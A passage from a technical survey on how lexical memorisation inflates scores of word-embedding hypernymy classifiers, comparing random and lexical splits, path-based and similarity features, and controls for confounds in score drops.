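The last sum multiplies numbers from one word's vector by numbers from the other's, so it depends on how the words combine. A linear classifier that uses only the plain difference vector has no such term. Roller and colleagues scaled all embeddings to length 1, so if every weight were −1, the total would be 2u·v − 2, which rises with the cosine similarity of the two words. When they left the squares out, accuracy on unseen words fell from 0.84 to 0.80, a drop equal to half of the full model's lead over concatenation.

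Washio and Kato made a cleaner comparison, with logistic regression for both methods and no squares. They used the nouns in *HyperLex*, the 2012 dataset by Baroni and colleagues, and EVALution, a dataset that covers several relations. These are the F1 scores for detecting hypernyms:

| Dataset | Difference, random split | Difference, lexical split | Concatenation, random split | Concatenation, lexical split |
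|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HyperLex* nouns | 0.740 | 0.622 | 0.775 | 0.649 |
| EVALution | 0.554 | 0.488 | 0.585 | 0.526 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.807 | 0.680 | 0.794 | 0.699 |

Here the two methods lose about the same amount, and concatenation is ahead on unseen words in all three datasets. On the 2012 data the ranking reverses in the opposite direction from the reversal on BLESS. The reversal that Roller and colleagues found therefore probably comes more from the cubic kernel and the squares than from subtraction.

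The 2012 data also show that a score can fall without a rise in false alarms. Under the lexical split, the concatenation classifier's precision rose from 0.766 to 0.821, while its recall fell from 0.824 to 0.608 because it was less likely to accept unfamiliar pairs and so missed many true ones.

### Text that links the two words

An embedding summarises the contexts of one word, so a pair of embeddings contains no record of the sentences in which both words occur. Shwartz and colleagues added this information with HypeNET, a system that collects the Wikipedia sentences containing both words and extracts the grammatical path between them. In "parrot is a bird", the path runs from *parrot* as the subject, through the verb *be*, to *bird*. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, turns each path into a vector. The average of these vectors, weighted by how often each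 path occurs, is in effect an embedding of the pair.

The combined version of HypeNET puts this vector between the two word embeddings and passes all three to a single output layer. Its score has the form:

score(x, y) = a · x + b · y + p · v(x, y) + c

The first two terms are a linear classifier's additive score. The new term, p · v(x, y), can differ by any amount between cat–animal and sofa–animal, so the proof that a linear classifier must fail on crossed pairs no longer applies.

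Shwartz and colleagues tested HypeNET on 70,679 word pairs from WordNet and three other databases. One pair in five was a hypernym pair, so answering yes every time would give an F1 of about 0.33. The other pairs had some other relation, such as part and whole. The table compares HypeNET with two simpler path methods, the best classifier that used only embeddings, and SLQS, an unsupervised measure of whether one word's typical contexts are less informative than the other's.

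| Method | Random split | Lexical split | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact paths | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.033 |
| Exact paths and generalised versions | 0.676 | 0.624 | 0.052 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.101 |
| Concatenated embeddings | 0.746 | 0.637 | 0.109 |
| HypeNET, paths and embeddings | 0.901 | 0.700 | 0.201 |
| SLQS | 0.589 | 0.464 | 0.125 |

The combined system scores best on both splits, but its score also drops the most when the test words are unseen. Adding embeddings to the paths raised the score by 0.140 on the random split and by only 0.040 with unseen words. Most of the gain on the random split therefore seems to have depended on having seen the words in training.

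Shwartz and colleagues attribute HypeNET's drop in performance to over-generalisation rather than lexical memorisation. On the random split, the system learned specific paths such as "X is Y published", which suits *magazine*, and "X is Y produced", which suits *film*. On the lexical split, it learned only the general path "X is Y" for these relations, which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem". This explanation is plausible for the path-only version, although learning a phrase that works for one category is close to memorising that category. It is less convincing for the combined version, which loses twice as much and differs only by including the embeddings.

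The SLQS result makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. SLQS can't memorise labels, because it learns nothing from the training pairs and the researchers only tuned its settings on the validation set. Its score still fell by 0.125, more than the embedding classifier's. The lexical test set may simply be harder, for example because it has a smaller share of true pairs.

Path-based methods also need word pairs that occur together often enough in the corpus. Shwartz and colleagues included only pairs connected by at least two different paths, which favours their method. Even so, in a sample of 50 true pairs that the system missed, 80% occurred together fewer than 25 times. The true pairs that it found occurred together about 100 times on average.

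Shwartz and Dagan (2016), in *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations*, extended the system to several relations at once. They did not use a lexical split, but one of their four datasets makes memorising unprofitable in another way. It is ROOT09, the data of Santus and colleagues with the added mismatched pairs, such as apple–animal. K&H+N, the largest dataset, has pairs from three subject areas. The scores are F1, averaged over the relations in proportion to their frequency:

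| Dataset | Paths only | Embeddings, linear | Embeddings, one hidden layer | Paths and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K&H+N | 0.550 | 0.904 | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| BLESS | 0.755 | 0.811 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| ROOT09 | 0.788 | 0.646 | 0.716 | 0.813 |
| EVALution | 0.503 | 0.525 | 0.571 | 0.600 |

On K&H+N and BLESS, adding paths barely improves a network with a hidden layer. On ROOT09, paths alone beat both embedding classifiers. The difference is greatest for hypernyms, where F1 was 0.25 for the linear classifier, 0.45 with a hidden layer, and 0.66 with paths alone. For members of the same class, which have no mismatched counterparts, the linear classifier scored 0.91.

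Shwartz and Dagan then examined the pairs that the combined system got right and the network with a hidden layer got wrong. On ROOT09 they traced 405 of 562 such errors, or 72%, to lexical memorisation. For example, the network had labelled toaster–vehicle a hypernym pair because that was the most frequent label for pairs ending in *vehicle*. The share was 47% on BLESS, 43% on EVALution and 34% on K&H+N. These figures cover only errors that adding paths corrected, so they don't show what share of all the network's errors came from memorisation. They do show that a network with a hidden layer doesn't always combine the two words, even though the layer makes this possible.

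Path-based models do poorly on synonyms, which rarely occur together in a sentence. On EVALution, the path-only system identified them with an F1 of 0.09, compared with 0.35 for the embedding network.

### The similarity of the two words

Cosine similarity is information about the word pair that takes much less work to obtain, because it can be computed directly from the existing embeddings. Under a lexical split, it beat all of Levy and colleagues' first supervised classifiers on two of five datasets.

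*HyperLex* found a similar result when it measured how well models' scores correlated with graded human ratings. Two human raters correlate at about 0.85. Under a random split, regression models trained on pairs of embeddings did better than the cosine similarity of the same embeddings. Under a lexical split, almost all the ordinary regressions and many of the ridge regressions did worse than cosine. Part of the regressions' advantage under the random split came from giving high scores to any pair with a frequent category word. People rated rib–animal 0.35 out of 10 and dinner–food 4.85, while ordinary regression predicted 6.94 and 9.36.

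However, the two *HyperLex* test sets are not equally difficult, as methods without training again show. A measure based on word frequency scored 0.299 on the random test set and 0.199 on the lexical one, while one based on WordNet distance scored 0.212 and 0.261. *HyperLex* attributes part of the difference to verbs, which make up 17.3% of the random test set and 26.4% of the lexical one. Similarity-based methods do better on verbs, so the lexical test set somewhat favours cosine.

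If a trained classifier lacks the similarity of the two words, the obvious remedy is to supply it. Levy and colleagues designed a kernel for this purpose:

K = ((x · y)(xᵢ · yᵢ))^(α/2) · ((x · xᵢ)(y · yᵢ))^((1−α)/2)

The first factor is large when the words within each pair are similar. The second is large when the new pair resembles the training pair word by word, and α sets the balance between the two. They also tried a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between two difference vectors and therefore includes x · y when multiplied out. These are the F1 scores under a lexical split:

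| Dataset | Best linear kernel | Gaussian kernel | Similarity kernel | Cosine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.367 | 0.407 | 0.332 | 0.461 |
| BLESS 2011 | 0.665 | 0.636 | 0.687 | 0.197 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.859 | 0.788 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.641 | 0.642 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.229 | 0.252 | 0.244 | 0.231 |

Levy and colleagues describe the improvement as incremental, which is fair for the table as a whole. But on the 2012 data, the similarity kernel gained 0.09 and overtook cosine. On the medical data, neither new kernel matched the 0.324 that a classifier had reached using only the second word.

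The 2012 data suit this remedy because the shuffled false pairs mostly join unrelated words. However, the reversed pairs, which make up a third of the false pairs, have the same cosine similarity as the originals. A perfect similarity test would accept all the true pairs and all the reversed ones, so its precision would be 0.75 and its F1 about 0.86. The similarity kernel's F1 of 0.859 is therefore no better than similarity could in principle achieve without distinguishing a pair from its reverse.

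Roller and Erk tried to combine similarity with what a linear classifier already does well. Their method works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier on the concatenated embeddings, and take the half of its weights that applies to the broader word. Call this vector p.
2. Record four numbers for each pair: the similarity of the two words, how strongly each word points in the direction of p, and the difference between those two strengths.
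3. Remove the direction p from every embedding, rescale the embeddings to length 1, and start again.

Each round has to find a new sign of a category word, because the previous one is no longer in the data. On BLESS, the first round found "such as" contexts, and the second added contexts with "including". After up to six rounds, a nonlinear SVM classifies each pair using all the recorded numbers. It can learn, for instance, to accept a pair if the words are similar and only the second looks like a category.

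They tested every model on unseen words, without a random split for comparison. F1 scores were:

| Model | Baroni 2012 | BLESS | Medical | Mixed relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.787 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.676 |
| Concatenation | 0.794 | 0.612 | 0.218 | 0.693 |
| Concatenation, differences and squares | 0.843 | 0.631 | 0.240 | 0.701 |
| Similarity kernel | 0.893 | 0.488 | 0.224 | 0.707 |
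| Repeated extraction | 0.901 | 0.631 | 0.260 | 0.697 |

Repeated extraction comes first or joint first on three of the four datasets. Its score of 0.901 on the 2012 data is higher than similarity alone could achieve, so it must also have learned something about direction. On BLESS, however, a linear classifier with squared differences does equally well. On the mixed relations, where answering yes every time would score 0.66, all five models score within about 0.03 of each other. The similarity kernel, which was Levy and colleagues' best method on BLESS, scores well below plain concatenation here, so its advantage there did not hold with different embeddings and splits.

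Roller and Erk also removed each kind of information in turn. On the 2012 data, F1 dropped by 0.099 without the similarity of the two words. It rose slightly without the signs of category words, because the same words occur in true and false pairs. On BLESS, removing the signs of category words lowered F1 the most, by 0.136, compared with 0.061 for similarity. Which information helps a classifier on unseen words therefore depends heavily on how the researchers made the false pairs.

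The simplest way to supply similarity is to multiply the two embeddings number by number and append the products to the input. If the classifier gives all the products the same weight, it gets the dot product x · y, and with different weights it can learn which parts of the embeddings should match. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* tested this on four datasets, with random splits, lexical splits and, where the data allowed, whole subject areas held out. Some of the best results used squared differences instead of products. The table gives the best F1 of each kind with GloVe embeddings:

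| Split and dataset | Linear | Linear, with products or squares | Nonlinear | Nonlinear, with products or squares | Second word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: BLESS | 0.838 | 0.895 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.893 |
| Random: K&H+N | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.964 |
| Random: ROOT09 | 0.659 | 0.846 | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.685 |
| Random: EVALution | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.521 |
| Lexical: BLESS | 0.706 | 0.745 | 0.630 | 0.738 | 0.699 |
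| Lexical: K&H+N | 0.740 | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.817 | 0.832 |
| Lexical: ROOT09 | 0.660 | 0.779 | 0.768 | 0.816 | 0.667 |
| Lexical: EVALution | 0.379 | 0.402 | 0.431 | 0.449 | 0.355 |
| New area: BLESS | 0.699 | 0.770 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.709 |
| New area: K&H+N | 0.386 | 0.397 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.486 |

The extra features helped linear classifiers every time, most of all on ROOT09, where a classifier has to reject mismatched pairs such as apple–animal. Nonlinear classifiers gained little on random splits but up to 0.108 on unseen words.

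On BLESS without the extra features, the nonlinear classifier led the linear one by about 0.10 on the random split but again fell behind on the lexical split, by 0.08. On ROOT09, the linear classifier scored 0.66 on both splits, presumably because the mismatched pairs had already made memorising single words useless.

The results were least encouraging on K&H+N, where a classifier that received only the second word scored 0.832 on unseen words, higher than any classifier that received both. Many methods assigned every pair from a new area to a single relation, so the low scores on this dataset also reflect how unevenly the relations are spread across the three areas.

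Average similarities on BLESS show why the products help only partly. They are 0.426 for members of the same class, 0.323 for parts, 0.279 for hypernyms and 0.141 for random pairs. A classifier can use similarity to reject a random pair such as cloak–hurl, but it is hard to tell a hypernym pair from a part-whole pair by similarity alone.

### Different training pairs

The remedies so far add information about the word pair to the classifier's input. Researchers can also keep the input the same and change the examples, so that the classifier gains less by relying on single words.

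Washio and Kato first took the ten most frequent category words in the training data and added more true pairs for them from WordNet. On the *HyperLex* lexical split, this increased the training set from 1,051 pairs to 1,637, yet F1 fell. Precision rose but recall dropped, because the classifiers concentrated on the frequent categories and rejected pairs with rarer ones.

Limiting the frequent categories had the reverse effect, and it also helped a stronger model, Roller and Erk's repeated extraction. With unseen words, the limit raised that model's score from 0.667 to 0.712 on *HyperLex* nouns, from 0.538 to 0.573 on EVALution, and from 0.772 to 0.801 on the 2012 data.

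Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2016), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, studied difference vectors for nine relations, including hypernymy, parts, plurals and past tenses. A linear SVM that only had to choose among the nine relations scored 0.97 on average. They then trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation and added random word pairs to the test set. For parts and wholes, precision fell to 0.13 because the classifier accepted noun pairs without that relation, such as series–radio.

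To correct this, they added two kinds of false pair to the training data. One reverses a true pair, and the other replaces its second word with the second word of another pair in the same relation. Precision for parts then rose from 0.13 to 0.95 and recall fell from 0.96 to 0.84, so F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.89. F1 for hypernymy hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.91, and F1 for the weakest relation, words with the prefix *re-*, fell from 0.44 to 0.23.

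They also repeated the test with separate vocabularies for training and testing. As they added more random pairs to the test set, the ordinary classifier's precision fell quickly. The classifier trained with the extra false pairs lost only a little precision, but its recall was much lower. Its F1 was clearly better when random pairs outnumbered related ones by five to one. The method removes the reward for checking each word separately, without adding new facts about any word. It can work only if the classifier can combine the two words, as the Gaussian kernel in this study could.

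The choice of training data can matter even more than these adjustments. Sanchez Carmona and Riedel (2017), in *How Well Can We Predict Hypernyms from Word Embeddings?*, compared six datasets, each with no words shared between its training and test sets. They drew 20 balanced samples of 400 training pairs from each dataset and tested every classifier on all six test sets, where guessing would be right half the time.

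| Training data | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on the 2012 test set | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baroni 2012 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.655 |
| BLESS | 0.642 | 0.578 | 0.547 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.520 | 0.563 | 0.534 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.510 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.540 | 0.546 | 0.526 |
| Weeds 2014 | 0.600 | 0.736 | 0.615 |

Only classifiers trained on the 2012 data were consistently useful. On four of the other five test sets, these classifiers beat those trained on each set's own training data. On the medical pairs, for example, they scored 0.653 against 0.522. Their high scores on the 2012 data are therefore unlikely to be due only to an easy test set.

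The near-chance accuracies understate what the classifiers learned. Sanchez Carmona and Riedel also calculated how often a true pair scores higher than a false one. On the medical data, this happened 70% of the time, even though accuracy was 52%. The classifier could partly separate true pairs from false ones, but its threshold for accepting a pair was badly placed.

They suggest that the 2012 data work well because the true pairs are similar in meaning and differ in generality. To test this, they assembled a new training set with the same pattern from all six sources. Training on it gave an average accuracy of 0.651, compared with 0.638 for pairs drawn at random, which is weak support. They also consider about a tenth of the true pairs in the Turney data spurious, since the two words are equally general. But Levy and colleagues had found that 77% of the true pairs in that dataset are not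 hypernyms and express other relations, such as coat–warmth. Low scores on it are therefore poor evidence of whether embeddings encode hypernymy.

### German words and signs

Çelikkol and Zhao (2026) report a far larger fall than any of these, on a different kind of task. In *How Do Lexical Senses Correspond Between Spoken German and German Sign Language?*, they matched German words, as used in particular sentences, to entries in a dictionary of German Sign Language. One German word can correspond to several signs. *Behandlung*, for example, has one sign for medical treatment and another for the handling of a matter. Çelikkol and Zhao annotated 1,404 uses of 32 words by hand.

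Their system uses a pretrained language model to embed the German word with its sentence, and does the same for the dictionary entries. It then retrieves the entries with the highest cosine similarity, without training a classifier. If no entry exceeds a threshold, it returns no match, which is the right answer for uses that have no suitable sign.

When the test words also occurred in the training data, accuracy was 88.52%. With entirely new words and signs, it was 17.59%. The two test sets differ a great deal in size:

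| Test set | Uses with a matching sign | Found | Uses without a match | Correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 105 | 86.67% | 17 | 100% |
| New vocabulary | 431 | 0% | 92 | 100% |

On new vocabulary, the system found none of the true matches. Its 17.59% accuracy comes entirely from the 92 uses for which "no match" was correct, so a program that always returned "no match" would have scored the same. The accuracy may instead be 21.3%, because the paper's description of the data gives 431 as the size of the whole new-vocabulary set, including those 92 uses.

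A score of exactly zero suggests a cause other than poor generalisation. Çelikkol and Zhao write that the system retrieved signs from the training data, and that the new test set contained only signs absent from that data. If they kept the same candidates for the second test, the right sign was never among them, and no embedding could have found it. A fairer test would add the new signs to the candidates without adding annotated uses of the new words.

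On familiar words, accuracy rose from 88.52% to 91.80% when Çelikkol and Zhao removed the sentence and gave the system only the German word. The sentence shows whether *Behandlung* refers to a patient or to paperwork, so the system got most answers right without the information the task was designed to test.

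## What the fall in scores measures

Removing shared words stops a classifier from memorising them, but it usually also leaves less training data, and a lexical split produces a different test set. Either change can lower a score by itself, so a fall of 15 points does not mean that memorisation had added 15 points. To isolate the effect of memorisation, researchers have to hold the other changes constant or measure them separately.

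### Fewer training pairs

In the data of Shwartz and colleagues, the random split has 49,475 training pairs and the lexical split has 20,335. A classifier trained on 41% of the data would probably do worse even if every test word appeared in its training set. The obvious control is to train again on 20,335 pairs drawn at random from the random split's training set, since any drop in score must then be due to having less data. Gupta and colleagues need this control less because they filtered the training data separately for each of many small test folds, so each filter had fewer words to remove. The hypernymy training sets in *RankAlign* are close in size: 3,000 pairs in the random split, 3,013 in the split with no shared broader words, and 2,676 in the split with no shared words at all.

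Randomly cutting the training set to the same size does not exactly match the effect of a lexical split. If a lexical split gives the training set 54% of the vocabulary, the set keeps about 29% of the pairs. A random split cut to 29% of the pairs keeps many more different words, with fewer pairs for each. A classifier that needs variety would therefore lose more from the lexical split than from the random cut.

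Classifiers of sensor data have a similar problem. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses recordings cut into overlapping windows. When windows of 700 readings start one reading apart, neighbours share 99.86% of their readings, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. Starting the windows further apart removes near-copies but also leaves fewer windows. Increasing the distance between starts from 2 readings to 100 lowered precision on random splits by a median of 0.256.

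To estimate how much of such a drop comes from lost data, the researchers split the data by device or by person, so that near-copies cannot appear in both the training and test sets. With these splits, doubling the step from 1 to 2 halved the number of windows and changed the median by at most 0.011. This is a good control, but it only tests a halving. Increasing the step from 2 to 100 removes about 98% of the windows, so lost data could still explain a good part of the 0.256 drop.

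### A different mix of test pairs

Precision depends on the test set as well as on the classifier. If r is recall, f the share of false pairs that the classifier accepts, and π the share of true pairs in the test set, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A classifier with recall r = 0.8 and false positive rate f = 0.1 has a precision of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.84 when half the pairs are true. When one pair in five is true, its precision falls to 0.67 and its F1 to 0.73. Vylomova and colleagues observed this effect when they added random pairs to a test set of unseen words. Precision fell, although the classifier and its training data stayed the same.

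Researchers can check for such changes by running simple baselines on both test sets. The always-positive baseline shows whether the share of true pairs changed. A method that learns nothing from labelled words can show whether the pairs themselves became harder. Shwartz and colleagues included one such method, the unsupervised measure SLQS, and its F1 fell by 0.125.

A smaller share of true pairs cannot fully explain that fall, because it would lower precision but not recall. Precision fell from 0.491 to 0.375, and recall fell from 0.737 to 0.610. The researchers had also tuned the threshold for answering yes separately for each split, and it rose from about 0.0005 on the random split to 0.0076 on the lexical one. A stricter threshold lowers recall but normally raises precision. Since both fell, the lexical test pairs were probably harder for SLQS. They may have included more part-whole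 pairs, which SLQS often accepts by mistake. Part-whole pairs made up 19 of 50 sampled false positives on the random split and 24 of 50 on the lexical one, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

Taken at face value, the SLQS result would explain all of the embedding classifier's 0.109 fall and all but 0.076 of the combined HypeNET system's 0.201 fall. But this subtraction is unreliable, because pairs that are hard for SLQS may not be equally hard for a classifier with embeddings. The choice of baseline also matters. On *HyperLex*, a frequency measure did worse on the lexical test set, while a measure based on WordNet did better.

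Comparing several trained models on the same two splits gives further evidence. *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection* (2018) describes HyperDef, which uses dictionary definitions as well as the words themselves. For most versions of HyperDef, the scores on the two splits were within 2% to 3% of each other, while another model in the comparison lost 11.5%. All the models lost the same training pairs and faced the same new test pairs, so these changes could explain the gap only if the other model was much more sensitive to them.

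### Chance

Roller and Erk found "considerable variance" between redrawn splits and concluded that one split is not enough. A rough calculation shows why. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is √(a(1 − a)/n) for a classifier with accuracy a on n independent pairs. For an accuracy of 0.80 on 1,000 pairs, that is 0.013.

Word pairs are not independent, however, because a classifier that misjudges a category word tends to get many of the pairs that contain it wrong. If each category has m pairs and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With nine pairs per category and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 0.023. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.033, so a fall of 0.05 could well be due to chance.

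This formula only covers the choice of test pairs. A new split also changes which words are available for training, so researchers should redraw the whole split several times and report the average fall in scores and its spread.

### Lost coverage

When the filter removes every training pair with *city*, the classifier can no longer memorise the labels for that word. It also loses most of its examples of how places relate to their categories. That leaves few labelled pairs in one region of the embedding space, where any classifier may do badly, even one that doesn't memorise.

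The score could fall because the filter removed shared words or because it left fewer place pairs to train on. To tell which, researchers could delete the same number of place pairs as the filter did, but choose pairs without any test words. If the score fell just as far, the shortage of place examples would explain the fall. This control is not always possible. If nearly all the place pairs end in a test word such as *city*, there are too few others to delete.

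Another option is to change only the test set. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) choose test pairs so that each item occurs about equally often in true and false pairs. The items can all have appeared in training, but knowing which label an item usually had there no longer helps the classifier.

One study tested models that predict which drugs act on which proteins. On an ordinary balanced test set, a baseline that used only the protein did about as well as the sophisticated models. On a test set with balanced labels for each drug and protein, such baselines fell close to chance, and a deep learning model called MIDTI dropped sharply towards their level. The training data were the same for both tests, so the drop can't come from lost data or coverage. A change in difficulty still could explain it, because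 the two tests use different false pairs.

### Dividing a 15-point fall

The following numbers are invented. A classifier scores an F1 of 0.85 on one random split and 0.70 on one lexical split, a fall of 15 points. The researchers then redraw both splits 20 times, and the averages are 0.84 and 0.71. The average fall is 13 points, so they put the other 2 down to chance. They add two controls and average each over the same 20 draws:

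| Condition (invented) | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random split, all training pairs | 0.84 |
| Random split, cut to the size of the lexical training set | 0.81 |
| Same size, with topics as thinly covered as in the lexical training set | 0.79 |
| Lexical split | 0.71 |

Finally, they run a baseline that learns nothing from labelled words, and it scores 2 points lower on the lexical test sets than on the random ones. The original fall then divides as follows:

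| Cause (invented) | Points |
|---|---|
| Chance in the first draw | 2 |
| Less training data | 3 |
| Lost coverage of some topics | 2 |
| Harder test pairs | 2 |
| Information about particular words | 6 |
| Total | 15 |

In this example, familiar words account for 6 points, less than half of the fall. That figure is what remains after subtracting the other estimated effects, so any errors in those estimates affect it too. It also includes the effect of associations between familiar words, such as *Einstein* with *scientist*, which are not lexical memorisation in the strict sense. The share assigned to each cause depends partly on the order in which the controls are applied, because losing a topic may lower scores more when training data are already scarce.

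### Close neighbours of the test words

A filtered score can also be too high. If *van* is a test word, the filter removes *van* from the training data but leaves *lorry*. Suppose training on pairs with *lorry* adds α times its embedding to a linear classifier's weights, and all embeddings have length 1. This raises the classifier's score for *lorry* by α and its score for *van* by α times the cosine similarity of the two words. If that similarity is 0.7, the score for *van* rises 70% as much as the score for *lorry*, even though *van* never appeared in the training data.

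*Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* objects that, even with a lexical split, a classifier can still memorise "regions in the vector space" that suit a particular slot. The paper recommends holding out whole domains. A classifier that has learned hypernymy from animals and tools should also recognise it among vehicles, where it has seen no examples.

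Counting exact repeats can understate how much the training and test sets share. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of neural networks on 56 artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule. Final test error was lower for languages in which more of the test strings had also occurred in training, with a correlation of −0.75 after training on 10 strings and −0.65 after 100. The researchers expected a stronger correlation from a measure that also counted shared parts of strings, because a network that memorises can reuse those too.

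Researchers can check directly whether test items have close neighbours in the training set. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) record how similar each test peptide (a short chain of amino acids) is to its nearest neighbour in the training set. To separate the sets, they link all peptides whose similarity exceeds a threshold and keep each linked group in the same set. The same could be done with words, but *van* may link to *lorry*, *lorry* to *train* and *train* to *station*, until one group contains most of the vocabulary. Lavertu and colleagues avoid this by dividing large groups into denser clusters, then deleting any training item that still has a link to a test item. On 11,059 peptides, this gave lower scores than either a random split or a standard clustering method.

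Holding out a whole domain makes the earlier problems worse, because it removes more examples than holding out a word and the new domain may contain a different mix of relations. BLESS has 17 domains, but K&H+N has only three, so with one used for testing and another for validation, the classifier can train only on the third. This may partly explain the low scores on new domains in K&H+N. Holding out domains also doesn't remove every shortcut, since classifiers given only the second word scored about as well on new BLESS domains as on unseen words.

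Whether close neighbours are a flaw depends on what the score is meant to show. A classifier used to extend a dictionary of vehicles should apply what it learned about *lorry* to *van*, and embeddings are useful because they allow this. But the stricter test is needed to support a claim that the classifier has learned hypernymy in general.

### Whether a word's past labels are evidence

Levy and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers learn the relation between two words. For that purpose, a test is flawed if it gives any credit for recognising one familiar word. Shwartz and colleagues published results on both splits but defended the random split as closer to practice, because a word's past labels can help when it appears in a new pair. They suspected that pairs in which both words are unseen were too rare to justify such a restricted training set.

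Probability theory supports part of this argument. The odds that a pair is true are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A classifier would lose useful information if it ignored how often pairs ending in a given word are true. Suppose 90% of pairs ending in *animal* are true, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. If the evidence from the two words together is four times as likely when the pair is true as when it is false, the posterior odds are 36 to 1, and the probability that the pair is true is about 97%.

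But the 90% comes from how the researchers built the dataset. If a system paired *animal* with every noun in a dictionary, perhaps only 5% of the pairs would be true. The same evidence would then give a probability of 17%, and a classifier that kept the old prior would accept many false pairs. A word's past labels are good evidence if the pairs in use resemble the training pairs. A random split cannot show whether they do, because it draws both sets from the same data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning generally. Random cross-validation mixes groups, places and periods across the training and test sets, so it hides the mismatch that arises when a system is used on new ones.

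Ahmadian and colleagues consider tests with no shared items too restrictive, especially when each example combines three or more items. They accept that an item's past labels can be real evidence, since some proteins bind to many drugs. But a model that relies on those labels will keep rejecting drugs for a protein with few known matches, even though the goal may be to find a rare match. They recommend reporting results from the balanced test alongside those from the usual one.

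### When memorising rare cases helps

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a mathematical reason to want some memorisation. Feldman measures how far a classifier has memorised the label of a training example by comparing training runs with and without it:

memorisation = P(right answer, trained with the example) − P(right answer, trained without it)

The theory treats data as a mixture of many groups, a few common and most rare. In a training set of n examples, many groups will have a single member. If such a group makes up about 1/n of all data, another member is fairly likely to turn up later, so remembering the one label improves accuracy. If the group is far rarer, remembering the label brings almost no benefit. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a classifier has to remember the label in both to be as accurate as possible.

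Feldman calculates the cost of not doing so for 50,000 training examples from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. Each one that the classifier fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common labels, guessing would still get a tenth of them right, so the total cost is about:

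0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

That is 7 percentage points on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

The argument does not justify the typical case of lexical memorisation. If 90 of 100 training pairs ending in *animal* are true, removing *dog–animal* hardly changes how the classifier labels that pair, because the other 89 true pairs still favour a yes. By Feldman's measure, the classifier has barely memorised the pair. The theory fits rare words better. In the 2012 dataset by Baroni and colleagues, half of the broader words in the true pairs occur only once, and remembering the label of such a word could help if it appears again.

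Feldman's theory fits even rare words imperfectly. It assumes that all members of a group have the same label, but pairs that share a category word can have different labels, as with *salmon–fish* (true) and *sofa–fish* (false). It also assumes that training and test data come from the same source, which a lexical split deliberately prevents. The theory therefore supports the random-split score as a measure of accuracy on similar data, but does not show that the classifier has learned a relation. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes it as unclear how far the theoretical settings in this line of work apply to more typical datasets.

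Later papers reach different conclusions. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them, which would include new pairs of familiar words.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes how memorisation can stop a model from learning the right pattern. In its example, a misleading cue agrees with most of the training labels but is unrelated to the test labels. The model learns the cue first, and its errors on the exceptions then push it towards the real pattern. If it can memorise the exceptions, those errors disappear and training no longer pushes it to learn that pattern. A word-pair classifier could fail in the same way if it relied on category words for most pairs and memorised the rest.

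### Separate scores for familiar and new words

Researchers could resolve much of the dispute by reporting a classifier's score separately for each kind of pair. *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (Park and Marcotte, 2012) proposed this for programs that predict whether two proteins interact, and divided test pairs into three classes. In C1 both proteins also occur in the training pairs, in C2 only one does, and in C3 neither does.

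Park and Marcotte tested seven methods on yeast and human data: four support vector machines, a random forest and two heuristic methods. Each method's performance differed significantly across the three classes, often by a large margin. They attribute these differences partly to proteins that occur unequally often in positive and negative training pairs, much as a category word can occur mostly in true pairs.

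In ordinary cross-validation, more than 99% of the test pairs were in C1, so the overall score was almost exactly the C1 score. The pairs that biologists might want to predict are divided very differently among the classes. The 21,946 human genes that code for proteins give 240,802,485 possible pairs, of which only 19.2% are in C1, 49.2% are in C2 and 31.6% are in C3. These percentages depend on the share of proteins that occur in the training data. If that share is about 44%, then 0.44² ≈ 0.19 of all pairs have two known proteins, and the other two percentages can be calculated in the same way.

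With separate scores, anyone can estimate accuracy for their own mix of pairs. Suppose a method is right on 90% of C1 pairs, 75% of C2 and 60% of C3. These accuracies are invented, but with the real human shares they give:

0.192 × 0.90 + 0.492 × 0.75 + 0.316 × 0.60 ≈ 0.73

Ordinary cross-validation would have given about 0.90. The calculation works for accuracy but not for F1, which has to be computed from the combined counts of right and wrong answers.

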